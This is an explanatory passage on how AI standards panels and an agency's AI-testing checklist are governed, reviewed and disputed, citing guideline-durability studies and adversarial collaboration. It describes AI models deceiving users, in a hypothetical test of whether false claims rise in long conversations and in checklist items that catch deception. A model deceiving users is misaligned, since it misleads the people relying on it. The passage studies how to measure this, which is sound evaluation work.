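People affected by a standard may not be represented on the panel that writes it. In Europe, groups for consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment have a right to join the working groups, and EU grants help pay for this. ANEC, the consumer group, has experts in every working group of JTC 21, and the small-business group leads the one that wrote the quality management standard. But ANEC's grant averages €1.37 million a year for standards of every kind, from toys to AI, and the environmental group seems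 to follow the AI work without taking much part. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the AI Act's Advisory Forum elected two co-chairs, one for commercial and one for non-commercial views, which is a simple safeguard the agency could copy.

A standard can also gain more authority than its panel earned. Companies may adopt voluntary guidance because insurers or customers ask for it, and after a few years hardly anyone remembers that the panel called it preliminary. Even a respected standard may not suit a new purpose. When the Commission checked whether an existing international standard on managing AI could satisfy the AI Act's quality management rules, it found that "risk" had fundamentally different meanings in the two and ruled the standard unsuitable. The Commission's experts check every draft against the law, which is probably the best reply to fears about the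 small drafting group. They sent the cybersecurity draft back for substantial rewriting. But a check against the law might not reveal that a test measures the wrong thing.

### How long recommendations last

A panel's recommendations can go out of date even if nobody challenges them. Neuman and colleagues (2014) followed 619 strong recommendations from 11 American cardiology guidelines, published between 1998 and 2007, into the next edition. In *Durability of Class I American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association Clinical Practice Guideline Recommendations*, they report that 80% survived, 9% were weaker or reversed in the new edition, and 11% had disappeared. Survival depended on the evidence:

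| Basis of the recommendation | Kept in the next edition |
|---|---|
| Several randomised trials | 90.5% |
| One randomised trial, or observational studies | 81.0% |
| Expert opinion | 73.7% |

Recommendations that rested on opinion were almost three times as likely to change or disappear as those with several trials behind them (26.3% against 9.5%). About three-quarters of the opinion-based recommendations survived, but this doesn't show that they were right, because the same organisations wrote both editions and may have kept some recommendations simply because nobody had tested them. The survival rate also ranged from 15% to 94% between guidelines, so an average from cardiology is weak evidence of how long a checklist for AI will last.

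Guidance on AI has had less time to become outdated. In *What Should I Do?*, Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026) asked 860 developers at Microsoft in 2025 where they did and didn't want AI in their work, and turned the answers into 35 guidelines. One is that developers should hold important changes for a person to approve. The researchers deliberately waited a year, then showed the guidelines to 258 other developers at Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub and the drug company Pfizer. Across all the guidelines, and leaving out "unsure" answers, developers called a guideline relevant in 91% of ratings and wanted to adopt it in 89%.

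That is encouraging, since AI coding tools changed a lot in that year. But the response rate at Microsoft was only 8.3%, and developers who liked the idea of guidelines may have been more willing to answer. The retest also measured whether developers liked the guidelines, not whether following them led to better software. The guideline on automating routine communication was supported by 62%, and the one on limiting AI's role in mentoring by 61%. Both fell below the 70% that the researchers describe as a common level of consensus, but the researchers kept them because a majority still supported them.

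The design was also much better at finding outdated guidelines than missing ones, because the second group mostly rated the existing list, though they could add comments. New interviews might have produced guidelines that nobody had thought of in 2025. When the agency retests its checklist, it should ask some experts what they would include before showing them the old version.

The agency has good reason to review its checklist every year. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found, it grows about tenfold in a year, and a test built around one-hour tasks will soon miss much of what models do. Items supported only by opinion could expire after a year unless the agency renews them, while items that have caught real deception could stay until someone shows they no longer work. The old pass mark should stay in force until a new one is ready, so that a late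 review doesn't leave government offices without a test.

### Turning a dispute into a test

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and write down in advance what each of them expects to find. Because they helped design the study, it's harder for them to dismiss an unwelcome result. The psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman did this in 2001, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, to settle a dispute about errors in judging probabilities.

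A panel and its challengers first have to find out what they disagree about. NTI's group plans a useful exercise for this. Members will apply the same test result to the same decisions about safeguards and release, then work out whether any differences come from how they read the evidence, which threat they have in mind or how much risk they accept. More data would help mainly with differences over the evidence and the threat.

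Suppose a tester on the agency's panel says that models deceive users more in long conversations. A company employee replies that long conversations contain more claims, so more of them are false. They agree to give a model the same kinds of task in short and long conversations. Graders who don't know either side's prediction will then check 3,000 claims from the short conversations and 3,000 from the long ones against the logs. The tester predicts that the share of false claims will be twice as high in the long conversations, and the employee predicts that it will be the same in both.

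If the graders find 30 false claims in the short conversations and 60 in the long ones, the rate in the long ones is twice as high, with a 95% interval from about 1.3 to 3.1 times, which rules out the employee's prediction. If they find 30 in each, the interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.7 times, which rules out the tester's. False claims may cluster in a few conversations, which would widen both intervals, so the two sides should agree beforehand on how to allow for that. They should also agree that the checklist will keep its item on long conversations if the employee's prediction is ruled out and drop it if the tester's is.

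The method works less well when the answer is decades away. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%, and neither moved much towards the other. The two groups also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would, on average, narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.
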